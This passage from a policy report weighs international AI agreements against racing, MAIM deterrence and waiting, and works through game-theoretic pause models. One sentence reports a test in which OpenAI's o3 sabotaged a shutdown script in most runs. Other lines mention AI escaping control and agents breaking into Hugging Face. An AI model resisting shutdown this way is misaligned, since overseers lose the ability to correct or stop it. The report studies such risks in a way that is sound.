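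Leicht claims that early agreement is very unlikely and that effort should move elsewhere. In *Press Play To Continue* (March 2026), he wrote that the obstacles to an enforceable pause treaty were "not outright impossible" to get around, though states had managed such things when the world was more united.

Wilkinson and colleagues come closest to claiming that early agreement is impossible. They call comprehensive early efforts "structurally impossible", but only under present conditions, and they accept that states can coordinate in some narrow areas. Their advice is more modest than Leicht's. They recommend investing in crisis preparation as an "explicitly second-best" approach, and do not tell anyone to stop seeking an agreement.

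Neither work estimates the chances of an early agreement or of a crisis that governments could use to reach one. Without at least rough estimates of both, it is hard to say where effort would do the most good.

### A crisis might not help

It follows from the irreversibility argument that the crisis may come too late. *Will there be warning shots?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, adds that any disaster people survive would almost certainly come from a system much weaker than a superintelligence, and so might not lead anyone to restrain stronger ones. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, for example, AI companies could say the problem was AI in the wrong hands, and that they should hurry to build better defences against pandemics.

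*Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* examines whether several possible disasters would serve as useful warnings. Such an event would have to come early enough and surprise people. They would also have to blame AI for it and turn against further development instead of wanting more. An engineered pandemic would certainly shock people, but investigators might never establish that AI had helped to make it. AI companies could also keep working during the pandemic, and governments might be so busy with the sick that they missed the last chance to restrain those companies.

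Military AI would probably fail as a warning shot for a different reason. An estimated 80,000 US personnel use the Maven Smart System, which speeds up target selection, but it has spread gradually, so no single moment has alarmed the public. A rival that saw it succeed would want its own. After a cyberattack on power or water supplies, governments might buy AI defences. The post concludes that there may be no warning shot that brings an adequate response, so governments should act now.

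These are rough judgements about events that haven't happened, and they leave out mass job losses and AI systems that escape human control, two of the events that seem most likely to turn people against AI development. *Preparing for a Warning Shot*, a post from February 2026, presents a useful warning as more likely. AI systems have proved very capable at some tasks and poor at others, so a system could misbehave openly before it was strong enough to get away with it. That makes it seem less likely that everything will look fine until humanity has already lost, as earlier writers often assumed.

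Wilkinson and colleagues would answer that governments can at least prepare to interpret a crisis correctly. They recommend joint investigations into its cause and exercises in which officials practise explaining it. This preparation would help if companies or rival states tried to shift the blame, but it cannot make the crisis happen in time.

### Bad settlements

Leicht himself raises the objection that leaders in a hurry make bad agreements. At Versailles in 1919, leaders sidelined experts whose ideas didn't fit the desire to punish Germany, and he argues that the resulting treaty contributed to the collapse of the Weimar Republic. Historians dispute how much the treaty was to blame. Still, after an AI disaster, leaders could plausibly punish the country where it happened without restricting laboratories elsewhere. Leicht proposes having good draft agreements and trusted experts ready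 before a crisis.

In *Press Play To Continue*, Leicht describes another way for a political opening to go wrong. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had just introduced a bill to stop data centre construction in the United States. Leicht thought it unlikely to pass, but allowed that upheaval caused by AI might unite enough people angry about jobs, wealth and technology companies to pass a national ban before the coming election and leave the treaty for later. Chips, money and talent would then move to countries without a ban. A crisis could therefore produce a unilateral pause instead of a mutual one.

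*Contra Leicht on AI Pauses* disputes this, predicting that American security officials would oppose a unilateral pause and that the president would veto it or seek an international one. Leicht replied in the comments that this would require officials strong enough to delay a popular measure for months or years, yet unable or unwilling to kill it. That does seem a narrow range of outcomes to rely on.

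The post makes a better point about Leicht's own programme, which starts with transparency and independent audits and adds stronger measures only when the evidence justifies them. If an audit found that only a worldwide pause would be safe, the treaty would take too long by Leicht's own estimate. His two essays together suggest that crisis diplomacy could quickly produce narrow agreements but not a verified limit on AI development, which would matter most.

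### Concern without a disaster

The machine-learning researcher David Scott Krueger argues in *Warning Shots: A Theory* that governments don't need a catastrophe to persuade them. In his experience, concern about AI has grown for more than 15 years, and very fast since the start of 2026. He thinks most people are inattentive or misinformed, and that campaigners can change both. He also thinks job losses might create the will to stop AI even if no system ever escaped control.

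Krueger also thinks people compare AI with the wrong disasters. Politicians could usually wait for a reactor to fail or a bank to collapse before acting, because their own lives weren't at stake. An AI catastrophe could kill them too, so if they understood this, they would treat it like the threat of war. He points out that governments understood what nuclear weapons could do before anyone had detonated one, and that the United States and the Soviet Union both said they wanted disarmament after the Second World War.

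The nuclear example is better evidence for Krueger's claim about belief than for a claim about agreement. Governments that understood the bomb early tried to build it, and the two powers never settled the details of disarmament. A leader who thinks of AI as a war threat might likewise try harder to build it first.

Recent evidence suggests that concern can grow without a mass-casualty disaster. In July, Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that employees of the leading AI companies, including senior executives, had signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) attributed the momentum for a slowdown to unsettling advances in AI capabilities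 over the summer, and reported that no company felt able to slow down alone.

Smaller incidents may have contributed, and Krueger counts the Hugging Face break-in as a mild warning shot. He claims that nobody has to die first, which is compatible with much of what Leicht says about reactive agreements. But the signatories were company staff, and they were asking for the ability to slow down later. Leicht could accept everything Krueger says about public concern and still doubt that it would lead the United States and China to agree on terms.

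### Work that serves both aims

People who hope for an early agreement and people who expect one only after a crisis would now do much of the same work. Both need draft treaty texts like the one by Scher and colleagues, inspection methods, and officials in rival countries who know one another. The tools that the "Pacing the Frontier" signatories asked for could enforce a treaty or help contain an emergency.

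A similar disagreement exists over the US–China dialogue on AI. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* reports that Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants the dialogue to aim for agreements that constrain Chinese AI development and modestly constrain American capabilities. The industry analyst Paul Triolo doesn't expect arms control, but thinks the dialogue could set up a "crisis management mechanism" with defined red lines. Under either plan, the two governments would first have to discuss which uses or abilities of AI they consider dangerous.

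The two groups would still write different treaties. Leicht criticises most existing proposals for assuming a long period of institution-building, and would prefer incomplete measures that leaders could adopt at short notice. Leaders could sign the MIRI draft in one night, but they could not carry it out until they had found the chips, which would take far longer. A binding limit on AI agreed in a crisis would therefore require states to develop verification beforehand, and some of that work, such as trial inspections, needs the rival's consent.

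## The case for racing, deterring or waiting

Some opponents of binding limits doubt that a rival would ever consent to inspections in good faith. Others think states can restrain each other without consent. Still others think nobody has shown a danger large enough to justify asking for consent. Few rule out limits permanently, but they would want very different things to happen first.

### Building a lead first

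Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made one of the best-known cases for racing in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He called hopes for an international safety treaty "fanciful". He argued that a government that feared superintelligence would also see that a rival a few months ahead might stay ahead permanently. It would therefore have a strong motive to break out of any agreement, and would suspect its rival of the same motive.

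Aschenbrenner did want a deal with China eventually, but only after the United States and its allies had built a lead large enough to give them time for safety work. Once China could see that it would lose, they would offer it a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise not to interfere in its affairs. In return, China would accept rules on safety and on the spread of the technology.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* applies similar reasoning to current diplomacy. It argues that no agreement can be effective while China thinks it can catch up and doesn't fear American reprisals for cheating, so Washington has to change those conditions first. It also says that nobody could verify an agreement even if China signed one. A longer American lead might make China more willing to sign, and perhaps to admit inspectors, but it wouldn't help the inspectors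 work out what a data centre was computing. People who want the United States to negotiate from a lead therefore also have reason to fund verification research now.

The lead also has to be the right size. If it is small, China will keep trying to close it. If it is decisive, the United States no longer needs much from China, and China has to rely on an American promise it could not enforce. China would probably also see a decisive lead coming, and the pre-emptive attack that Katzke and Futerman warn about would be most tempting just before the Americans were ready to make their offer.

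Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, doubts that such leads last. He reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months. He argues against the belief that a country becomes safer by dropping its own AI rules, so his evidence doesn't show that a treaty would work. But diplomats could do little with a lead that disappears within months. Someone who shares Aschenbrenner's view would answer that Washington can widen the gap by keeping advanced chips out of China.

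Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, want those controls without the bargain. Writing for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American defence think tank, they agree with the strategist Colin Gray that arms races are about politics. They argue that the United States and China want different world orders and that each sees AI as a means of getting its own, so a treaty on AI would not resolve the conflict. They think China favours arms control because it intends to cheat while American courts hold American companies to the rules, and because it is behind and would gain if everyone else slowed down. They put the chance that a treaty would limit advanced work in autocratic states at "essentially zero".

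Dodge and Hochberg think China welcomes limits because it has fallen behind, whereas the Council on Foreign Relations thinks it resists real limits because it hopes to catch up. Both could be true if China wants a treaty that won't be enforced. But a country that is behind could also sign sincerely, to secure the enforced tie that the AI Futures Project thinks might attract Beijing. Proposing terms with real inspections would help show whether China would accept enforcement. The Center for American Progress urged something similar before US–China talks planned for September 2026. It wanted the two governments to discuss ways to moderate the pace of AI development, and thought it would be more foolish not to test the opening than to test it.

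Dodge and Hochberg's main technical objection is that arms control depends on counting weapons, which can't be done with AI. A lawyer, a fraudster and a biologist could all use the same model on the same day, and an inspector who checked the equipment afterwards could not tell their uses apart. This is a serious problem for any rule about how people use AI. It matters less for the MIRI draft, which would cap the computation used for training, whatever its purpose.

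They reply that computing time can't be capped either, and point to how badly export controls work. In February 2025, for example, Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers that contained restricted Nvidia chips. But their own strategy relies on the same controls to preserve the West's lead. They cite estimates that the West's hold on chips and chipmaking tools could last five to ten years, and expect it to last ten only if enforcement becomes much stricter. If governments can trace chips well enough to deny them to China for a decade, they could use many of the same methods to check a treaty.

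Denying chips to China would also do nothing about an American company that lost control of its own system. Dodge and Hochberg take that possibility more seriously than their conclusion suggests. They describe a test by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs when nobody had explicitly told it to allow the shutdown. They infer that controlling the spread of advanced AI is very important, but still recommend moving as quickly as possible.

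Aschenbrenner and the Council on Foreign Relations would accept limits after a shift in power, once China had lost hope of winning or come to fear the penalty for cheating. Dodge and Hochberg name no such condition, but their theory implies that the Chinese government would have to change what it wants from the world order.

### Deterrence in place of a treaty

A state that distrusts treaties can still threaten to wreck a rival's AI project. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) call a stand-off based on such threats mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was running the data company Scale AI at the time.

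They reject a moratorium because armies want many of the abilities that it would forbid. Without verification, each side would suspect the other of secret work and carry on. MAIM is supposed to produce restraint without trust, in roughly these steps:

1. Each state spies on the other's most advanced AI projects.
2. If it sees a bid for dominance, it sabotages the project. It might start with covert interference, move to open cyberattacks and then to strikes on data centres, and finally threaten targets that have nothing to do with AI.
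3. Each state expects this response, so neither begins a project that would provoke it.

The clearest trigger for sabotage under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is what Hendrycks and colleagues call an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems design their successors with no human researchers involved. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, draws a looser comparison with nuclear weapons than the name suggests. Nuclear deterrence threatens revenge after an attack, whereas MAIM threatens to stop a project before it is finished, so it works even if the victim never learns who did the damage. Hendrycks and Khoja think states have the means to do this because data centres are too big and too hot to bury easily, security at most AI companies is poor, and the chip supply chain is fragile.

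In its simplest form, deterrence means only that each state expects the other to act against it if it goes too far in developing AI. Neither has accepted any obligation, so this is not a binding mutual constraint.

MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, an essay by David Abecassis, tests MAIM against conditions that deterrence theorists consider necessary. The deterring state needs a red line that it can describe and monitor, and that a rival must cross to reach the forbidden goal. It also needs a threat that the rival believes and that would do the rival more harm than the goal is worth. Abecassis thinks MAIM has trouble meeting nearly all of these conditions.

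Each new model does somewhat more of its developers' work, so a state could gradually approach fully automated AI research without taking any single step that justifies an attack. Ordinary improvements in programming ability also make a model better at AI research. Even the developers have trouble predicting what their next model will do, and a foreign intelligence service would have to judge it from outside. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), by Jason Ross Arnold, likewise argues that reliable observation is harder than MAIM's proponents admit.

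Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to give states leverage to demand inspections. The MIRI essay calls this circular, because a state needs inspections to know when its threat applies. The state could avoid this problem by threatening something other than the suspect project, but that would amount to blackmail.

The objection about strength is harder to answer. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) point out that a state whose project is sabotaged loses no more than it would by stopping the project itself. It may as well try. Suppose a state values success at 50 times what the attempt costs. If sabotage only ends the project, it has to succeed more than 98 percent of the time to make trying a bad bet. If successful sabotage also came with wider attacks that cost the state as much as success was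 worth, it would have to succeed more than 49 percent of the time.

Those numbers are invented, and they leave out the risk of losing control of the system, which ought to make trying less attractive. But they show why the MIRI essay predicts that MAIM will drift from sabotage towards threats of general war. Abecassis doubts that sabotage could come close to 98 percent. The Stuxnet computer worm, a famous success against Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. In war games about AI, he has seen the two sides sabotage each other repeatedly and keep going at a slower pace. An article from the Lowy Institute argues that a winner-takes-all prize defeats deterrence altogether, leaving both countries in a "suicide region" where each knows the technology is unsafe but is more afraid of losing the race.

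Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful without stopping every project. A state that insisted on racing would have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow it down, and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. They expect a recursion to take months or years to produce superintelligence, long enough for a rival to act. They also argue that red lines don't have to be exact. The United States has never specified how large a cyberattack would bring a nuclear response, and nobody has tested the threshold. Finally, they say critics blame MAIM for dangers that any race to superintelligence would create, including attacks based on bad intelligence.

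The last reply is right that states may attack each other's data centres whether or not anyone has written a theory about it, but that doesn't mean governments should plan to rely on such attacks. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid protecting their projects in ways that a rival could take as a drastic escalation, because a project that nobody can sabotage leaves a rival with worse options. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum write that if AI projects become resistant to cyberattack and sabotage, only the threat of missiles remains. MAIM therefore requires a government to leave its most valuable technology exposed to its main enemy while protecting it from thieves and terrorists.

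Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend nearly the opposite. They want the United States to make its AI industry resilient and prepare defences against a rival's AI-enabled weapons, so that it could survive the transition whoever reaches AGI first. Their strategy does not aim to win the race or limit its pace. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, would add mutual restraint and assurances to resilience. Both proposals would replace threats of preventive war. This advice is dangerous if vulnerability keeps the peace, while MAIM is dangerous if vulnerability invites attack, and nobody has evidence from an actual AI crisis to settle the matter.

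The supporters of MAIM are nevertheless closer to the treaty-writers than most summaries imply. Hendrycks and Khoja present deterrence as a way to keep the situation stable for some years, until states can verify each other's conduct. They would accept a negotiated halt if it came with a robust way to detect and stop violations. The MIRI essay keeps the threat of force but would move the red line back to chip factories or large concentrations of chips, which spies and satellites can look for. That is close to enforcing the MIRI draft treaty against states that haven't signed it. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, distinguishes a coalition that attacks after a breach of published standards from a state that attacks because it is frightened. The distinction seems right to me in substance but awkward in practice, because the target may not see the difference.

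### Speed as a source of stability

Brundage makes that point in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of essays that RAND and the University of Pennsylvania commissioned. In the same collection, the political scientist Sarah Kreps makes an unusual argument against slowing down. She thinks the main danger lies in the long period before AGI arrives, when governments cannot tell what their rivals have or intend.

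Kreps builds on the security dilemma, the political scientist Robert Jervis's account of how one state's precautions frighten another. If a state can't tell whether a rival's preparations are defensive or offensive, it assumes the worst and arms itself, which frightens the rival. The United States and the Soviet Union were in this position between 1945 and 1962, and went through repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. AI is harder to observe than missiles because much of the progress is in code and data that companies own. A slow approach to AGI would prolong the period in which states have to guess what their rivals are doing.

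She also expects AGI itself to help. Governments could use it to simulate the effects of sanctions or a blockade and to estimate how an opponent would read a move. If rival systems used common testing methods and gave similar forecasts, leaders would be less likely to misunderstand each other. States and companies could agree on those methods while keeping their own systems.

Much of this argument assumes, as Kreps openly states, that governments can see enough of each other's progress to update their expectations, for instance through published test results or estimates of computing power. But a race gives them reasons to hide that information. Kreps admits that openness is a prisoner's dilemma, in which a state that reveals its progress can lose to one that doesn't. Moving faster would shorten the period of uncertainty, but it might also make each month more uncertain and leave less time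 to correct a mistake.

Brundage thinks the speed is already doing harm. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each have policies that allow them to relax safeguards if competitors do. Companies that once held a finished model back for many months now typically give outside testers a few days to a few weeks. He worries about a "flash war", in which automated systems on both sides respond to each other faster than humans can intervene. He also worries that a state might strike early because it thinks a rival's AI is about to neutralize its nuclear deterrent.

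The two also expect AGI at very different times. In 2025 Kreps placed it 15 to 30 years away. Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. If he is roughly right, the ambiguous period will be short whatever governments decide, and there is little to gain by hurrying. Recent events suggest that rapid progress can surprise outsiders. According to Dodge and Hochberg, Anthropic disclosed in April 2026 that an unreleased model had found thousands of unknown security flaws, including some in every major operating system. Foreign governments that weren't spying on Anthropic didn't know this until the company chose to disclose it.

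Kreps doesn't say what would persuade her to accept a ceiling on AI development. But she objects to slowness because of the ambiguity that comes with it, so her argument is compatible with a ceiling that brought enough inspection to remove that ambiguity. A treaty would need the compute tracking and hardware audits she recommends. Brundage wants common safety standards, independent compliance checks and penalties for violations in place before a crisis.

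Both essays leave open how much the winner of a race would gain. James Fearon, in the same collection, argues that it would be much less than people assume. Nuclear weapons let a country destroy its enemy's cities without first defeating its army. To escape that threat, a state with AGI would need either a first strike that destroyed every enemy nuclear weapon or a nearly perfect defence.

A first strike would have to find submarines, mobile launchers and hidden bombs at once, using thousands of components in an operation that nobody could rehearse at full scale. The target could add decoys or move its weapons at random. Even a perfect missile shield would leave other routes open, such as smuggled bombs. An AI system, however intelligent, cannot extract information that isn't there, and Fearon doesn't see how it could give leaders a trustworthy estimate of their chances of success. North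 Korea has about 7 percent of the US population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make an invasion extremely dangerous. A richer, cleverer America would face the same problem.

In terms of the two games, Fearon's argument raises the payoff of holding back alone and lowers the payoff of racing alone. When holding back alone had a payoff of −10, a state had to be more than 92 percent sure that its rival would also hold back before restraint made sense. If nuclear weapons would still protect a state that held back alone, that payoff might be nearer 1, and the state would need to be only a little more than half sure. Both changes make restraint easier, but they also weaken Katzke and Futerman's argument, since a rival that expects its deterrent to survive has less reason to attack.

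Fearon's argument applies only to states with well-hidden nuclear forces, and he accepts that better targeting could help China seize Taiwan. He also has no considered view on AI systems that threaten people of their own accord. A state could be safe from its rival's superintelligence and still lose control of its own. He does stress the risks of mass propaganda and of terrorists with biological weapons. He thinks Washington and Beijing might have enough in common to agree on controls against bioterrorism, though the same research has large peaceful uses and would be hard to monitor.

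Even if he is right, leaders may not believe him. In another of the essays, Karl Mueller argues that stability depends on what decision-makers expect AI to do, regardless of what it can actually do. A government that wrongly thinks its deterrent is about to fail may still attack.

### Limits as premature

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, question whether AI will change the world quickly, as advocates of racing and most advocates of a halt assume it will. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI with electricity and the internet, which took decades to change the world. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they redesigned their factories. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that turning AI methods into products is slower than improving the methods, and that getting organisations to adopt the products is slower still. They expect adoption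 to take longest where mistakes could kill people.

Narayanan and Kapoor regard a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI as speculative, by which they mean that nobody knows whether the true risk is more than zero. They object to drastic measures partly because those measures have dangers too. Restricting powerful AI to a few approved developers, for example, concentrates power and makes everyone depend on those developers' security. They would rather make society more resilient, for example by strengthening defences against cyberattacks, and collect better evidence about what AI is doing.

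This view gives little support to those who favor racing. An article in Lawfare argues that AI has no finish line comparable to the Moon landing. It recommends applying the same cost-benefit analysis to AI as to other technologies, and judging American leadership partly by whether American systems are reliable and safe. In the July 2026 Brookings commentary, Mark MacCarthy and Carl Schonander want US–China talks to remain a modest exchange of technical practices in areas such as cybersecurity and weapons misuse. They would exclude export controls from the talks and not negotiate any limits.

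Waiting is attractive because an agreement has drawbacks from the first day. A decades-long halt would delay medicines and scientific work, perhaps to prevent something that was never going to happen. Governments have good reason to wait if they expect to know more in five years and can still act then. According to the irreversibility argument, however, it would be too late to act by then.

Slow adoption is also only partly reassuring. It limits how fast AI changes hospitals and banks, but a developer can run a dangerous system before any of them has bought it, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face were OpenAI's own. Narayanan and Kapoor make a stronger case for defences that would help against many kinds of failure, because those are worth having even if their forecast is wrong.

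In a joint article in late 2025 with members of the AI Futures Project, they agreed that governments should be able to track what AI companies are doing, and that a secret intelligence explosion, with AI rapidly improving AI out of public view, would be bad. Evidence of one would presumably lead them to support stronger measures, though not necessarily a treaty, which might be hard to arrange by then.

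### Four questions behind the disagreement

These writers disagree about China, nuclear weapons and the pace of technology, but most of the disputes relevant to an early agreement are about four questions.

1. **Does restraint pay before anyone has shown the danger?** Katzke and Futerman think it does for any government that believes in a decisive advantage. Aschenbrenner thinks it pays only after one side has a clear lead. Narayanan and Kapoor would not accept large costs for a risk that may be zero.

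2. **Does history require a shock?** Leicht expects states to agree only in response to events. Brundage concedes that nuclear hotlines came after the Cuban missile crisis, but thinks governments can do better this time. Dodge and Hochberg draw a bleaker lesson from Versailles and the Cold War, that determined rivals cheat even after they have signed.

3. **Do warnings change policy?** People who would wait are counting on governments to act when the evidence arrives. Hendrycks and colleagues need something similar, because deterrence fails if intelligence agencies see a dangerous project and their leaders don't respond. If governments tend to ignore warnings or treat them as reasons to go faster, both positions become much weaker.

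4. **How long does an agreement stay possible?** A state that builds a lead first assumes that it can still stop when it has one. Supporters of MAIM hope that sabotage will buy time for verification. If better algorithms make chips less important, or AI research speeds up sharply, either plan could run out of time while it appeared to be working.

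## When restraint beats racing in formal models

Whether a state does better by holding back than by racing depends on how much it wants to win, how badly it wants to avoid a catastrophe, and how much its own choice changes the chance of either. Game theorists have built models that put a number on each. The numbers are mostly guesses, but they help identify which beliefs would have to change before a state that now prefers to race would prefer to stop.

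### The original race model

Much of this work goes back to *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team chooses how many precautions to take. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its ability minus its precautions, and the highest score wins. The winner's precautions determine the chance that its AI is safe. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0. The value of a safe win to the losing teams depends on "enmity". At full enmity, a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster.

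Each team cuts precautions until the extra chance of winning no longer justifies the extra risk. Suppose no team knows its own ability, and the teams' abilities differ by no more than a team could gain by dropping every precaution. The chance of disaster is then 50 percent for two teams at full enmity and 80 percent for five. Halving the enmity between the two teams eliminates the risk. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that rivals should build trust or merge their projects.

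In the earlier models, however, a disaster is never worse than losing to a complete enemy. Most people who want limits on AI think human extinction would be far worse than that, and later models allow for this possibility.

### Thresholds for a pause

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, ask when two self-interested states would keep a moratorium on superintelligence. Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which organised a 2025 call to prohibit it. Their answer depends on four variables:

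- The capability gap (Δ) is the frontrunner's lead over the laggard, combining such things as computing power, research progress and national wealth.
- The winner's advantage (W) runs from 0, where the loser does as well as the winner, to 1, where the winner takes everything.
- The cost of uncontrolled superintelligence (C) falls on both states whichever of them caused it. A safe win is worth 1, so a C of 3 means a catastrophe three times as bad as a safe win is good.
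- Technological uncertainty (σ) makes the outcome less predictable. When it is low, a small advantage nearly guarantees victory.

Each state either pauses or races. A state that pauses and wins does so safely. Racing makes a state more likely to win, but if it wins, it has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. When two states are equal and σ is 0.1, a state that races while its rival pauses wins 82 percent of the time.

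Roussel and colleagues take the 15 percent from surveys of AI researchers, including the one that Scher and colleagues cite. The median forecast of human extinction is often around 5 percent, but an older survey put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at 31 percent. Fifteen percent is a reasonable guess from those figures, but the surveyed researchers were estimating the overall danger from AI. The model requires an estimate of the danger that a state adds by racing instead of pausing, which nobody has asked them for.

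For each state there are two thresholds. One is how large C must be for the state to keep pausing while its rival also pauses:

C > W/(1 − s) × (1 − e^(−B)) × L − 1

The other is how large C must be for the state to pause even while its rival races:

C > sW/(1 − s) × (e^B − 1) × L − 1

Here s is the chance that a racing winner avoids catastrophe (0.85), and L is the state's chance of losing if both states make the same choice, which is one half for equals. B = (1 − s)/σ measures the boost from racing, and e is about 2.718. For equal rivals, these formulas give the following results.

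| Winner's advantage (W) | Uncertainty (σ) | C needed to keep a joint pause | C needed to pause while the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |

Roussel and colleagues describe four "worlds". With the numbers in the top row, the two states are in Preemption if C is below 1.6, and a race is the only stable outcome. If C is between 1.6 and 8.9, they are in Trust, which is the trust dilemma again. Above 8.9, they are in Safe Harmony, where each would pause whatever the other did.

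The fourth world, Subversion, arises only when the rivals are unequal. Suppose the frontrunner's lead is large enough that it would win 88 percent of the time if both paused. It has little to gain by racing, so it will pause even against a racing laggard once C exceeds about 1.4. The laggard can raise its chance of winning from 12 percent to 38 percent by racing, and will keep racing until C exceeds about 3.6. If C is 2, the frontrunner pauses and the laggard tries to overtake it.

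This gives some support to Aschenbrenner's idea of building a lead before seeking a deal. Once C passes 3.6, both of these unequal states pause without having to trust each other, whereas equal states would need a C of 8.9. But the lead only helps if the laggard is also worried enough about losing control. Otherwise, it will see the frontrunner's caution as an opportunity.

The model generously assumes that if both states pause, one of them still ends up with a superintelligence, and it is certain to be safe. Such a pause is closer to slow, careful development than to the decades-long halt in the MIRI draft treaty. A state would have less reason to pause if it thought that years of extra work would leave some risk, or that the pause might never end. Roussel and colleagues also describe σ as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible. In their formulas, though, somebody always wins,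 and a higher σ only makes the winner harder to predict, so the formulas don't cover a government that thinks the whole project will fail.

### A change of belief

A simpler example, made up for this report with numbers chosen for easy arithmetic, shows how beliefs can affect whether states race. A safe win is worth 1 to a state, a loss is worth 0, and a catastrophe is worth −C to each. If two equal rivals both pause, each has an even chance of a safe win later, so a joint pause is worth 0.5 to each. If one state breaks the pause and races alone, there is a 15 percent chance of catastrophe. If no catastrophe happens, the lone racer wins 90 percent of the time.

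Racing alone is then worth 0.85 × 0.9 − 0.15C, or 0.765 − 0.15C, which is less than 0.5 once C exceeds about 1.8. If the state believes the risk is only 5 percent, racing alone is worth 0.855 − 0.05C, which falls below 0.5 only once C exceeds about 7.1.

If a government for which C is 3 believes the risk is 5 percent, it values racing alone at about 0.71 and will break the pause. If it comes to believe the risk is 15 percent, it values racing alone at about 0.32 and will keep the pause, even though its rival, its technology and its opinion of how bad a catastrophe would be have not changed. Its choice changes at a believed risk of just over 10 percent.

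*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a forum post from 2026, reaches a similar result from a different starting point. The post gives a joint pause a value of zero, because nobody builds anything. If catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, a 10 percent risk is enough to make each state prefer a joint pause to racing alone. If it is 99 times as bad, 1 percent is enough. A commenter replies that a leader might expect superintelligence to cure ageing and let them live more or less for ever. Such a leader would value winning much more, and would have to see a higher risk before stopping.

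Conversely, a government that thinks its engineers have nearly solved the control problem will lower its estimate of the risk and may no longer favour a pause. In the formulas of Roussel and colleagues, a lower risk also means racing gives a smaller boost, since a team gains speed only by giving up safety. For equal rivals with W at 1 and σ at 0.1, cutting the risk from 15 to 5 percent raises the threshold for keeping a joint pause from 1.6 to 2.9, a smaller rise than in the simpler example.

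Better inspections could keep a pause stable even if states' fears stayed the same. At a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, a state with a 90 percent chance of winning by racing alone would gain from breaking the pause unless C, which measures how much worse a catastrophe is than losing, exceeded about 1.8. If its rival could detect cheating early enough to cut that chance to 70 percent, the threshold would fall to about 0.6. At 58 percent, the state wouldn't gain from breaking the pause even if a catastrophe were no worse than losing.

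Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, make detection the centre of their model. They study AI chips with a built-in processor that could prove to outsiders how someone was using them. In their model, an agreement between equals is stable if

(value of winning) × (1 − risk of catastrophe) × (cheater's chance of winning) < 1

where keeping the agreement is worth 1. Suppose winning is worth 1.5 and an uncontrolled race carries a 10 percent risk. Cheating then pays only if the cheater has at least a 74 percent chance of winning, and Aarne and Petrie think fast detection could prevent that. But if winning is worth 2, a 56 percent chance is enough. So the result depends heavily on how much a government wants to dominate its rival, which no inspector can measure.

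### When the rival is already racing

If the other state is racing and shows no sign of stopping, a state can no longer eliminate the risk by pausing. It has to consider how much risk it would add by racing too.

In the simpler example, a state that pauses while its rival races wins 10 percent of the time if there is no catastrophe, and two racing states each win half the time. The table compares three assumptions about how joining the race affects the total risk.

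| Risk if only the rival races | Risk if both race | Value of pausing | Value of racing | When pausing is better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 25% | 0.085 − 0.15C | 0.375 − 0.25C | C above 2.9 |
| 15% | 15% | 0.085 − 0.15C | 0.425 − 0.15C | Never |
| 25% | 20% | 0.075 − 0.25C | 0.400 − 0.20C | Never |

If joining the race raises the risk of catastrophe from 15 to 25 percent, a state that fears catastrophe enough will pause alone. If joining adds no risk, C has the same weight in both columns and cancels out, so racing is better by 0.34 however bad the catastrophe would be. The state in the bottom row thinks it is more careful than its rival, so it expects joining to lower the risk. A larger C gives it more reason to race.

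Tan's "suicide region" comes from the same kind of cancellation. Tan compares the leader's position with the follower's just before someone deploys AGI. The leader pays the cost of deployment and gets the prize if the system is safe. The follower pays nothing and, if the winner takes everything, gets nothing. If the system is unsafe, both suffer the same disaster with the same probability, so the disaster drops out of the comparison.

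Suppose the prize adds 1 to a state's payoff, deployment subtracts 0.1, and a disaster subtracts 10 from each state's payoff. If the system has an 85 percent chance of being safe, leading has an expected payoff of −0.75 and following has one of −1.5. Both states would be better off if nobody deployed, but each would rather deploy first than let the other do so. Tan calls the range of cases where this happens the suicide region. The region grows as the disaster gets worse, because more deployments become harmful while the incentive to deploy first stays just as strong.

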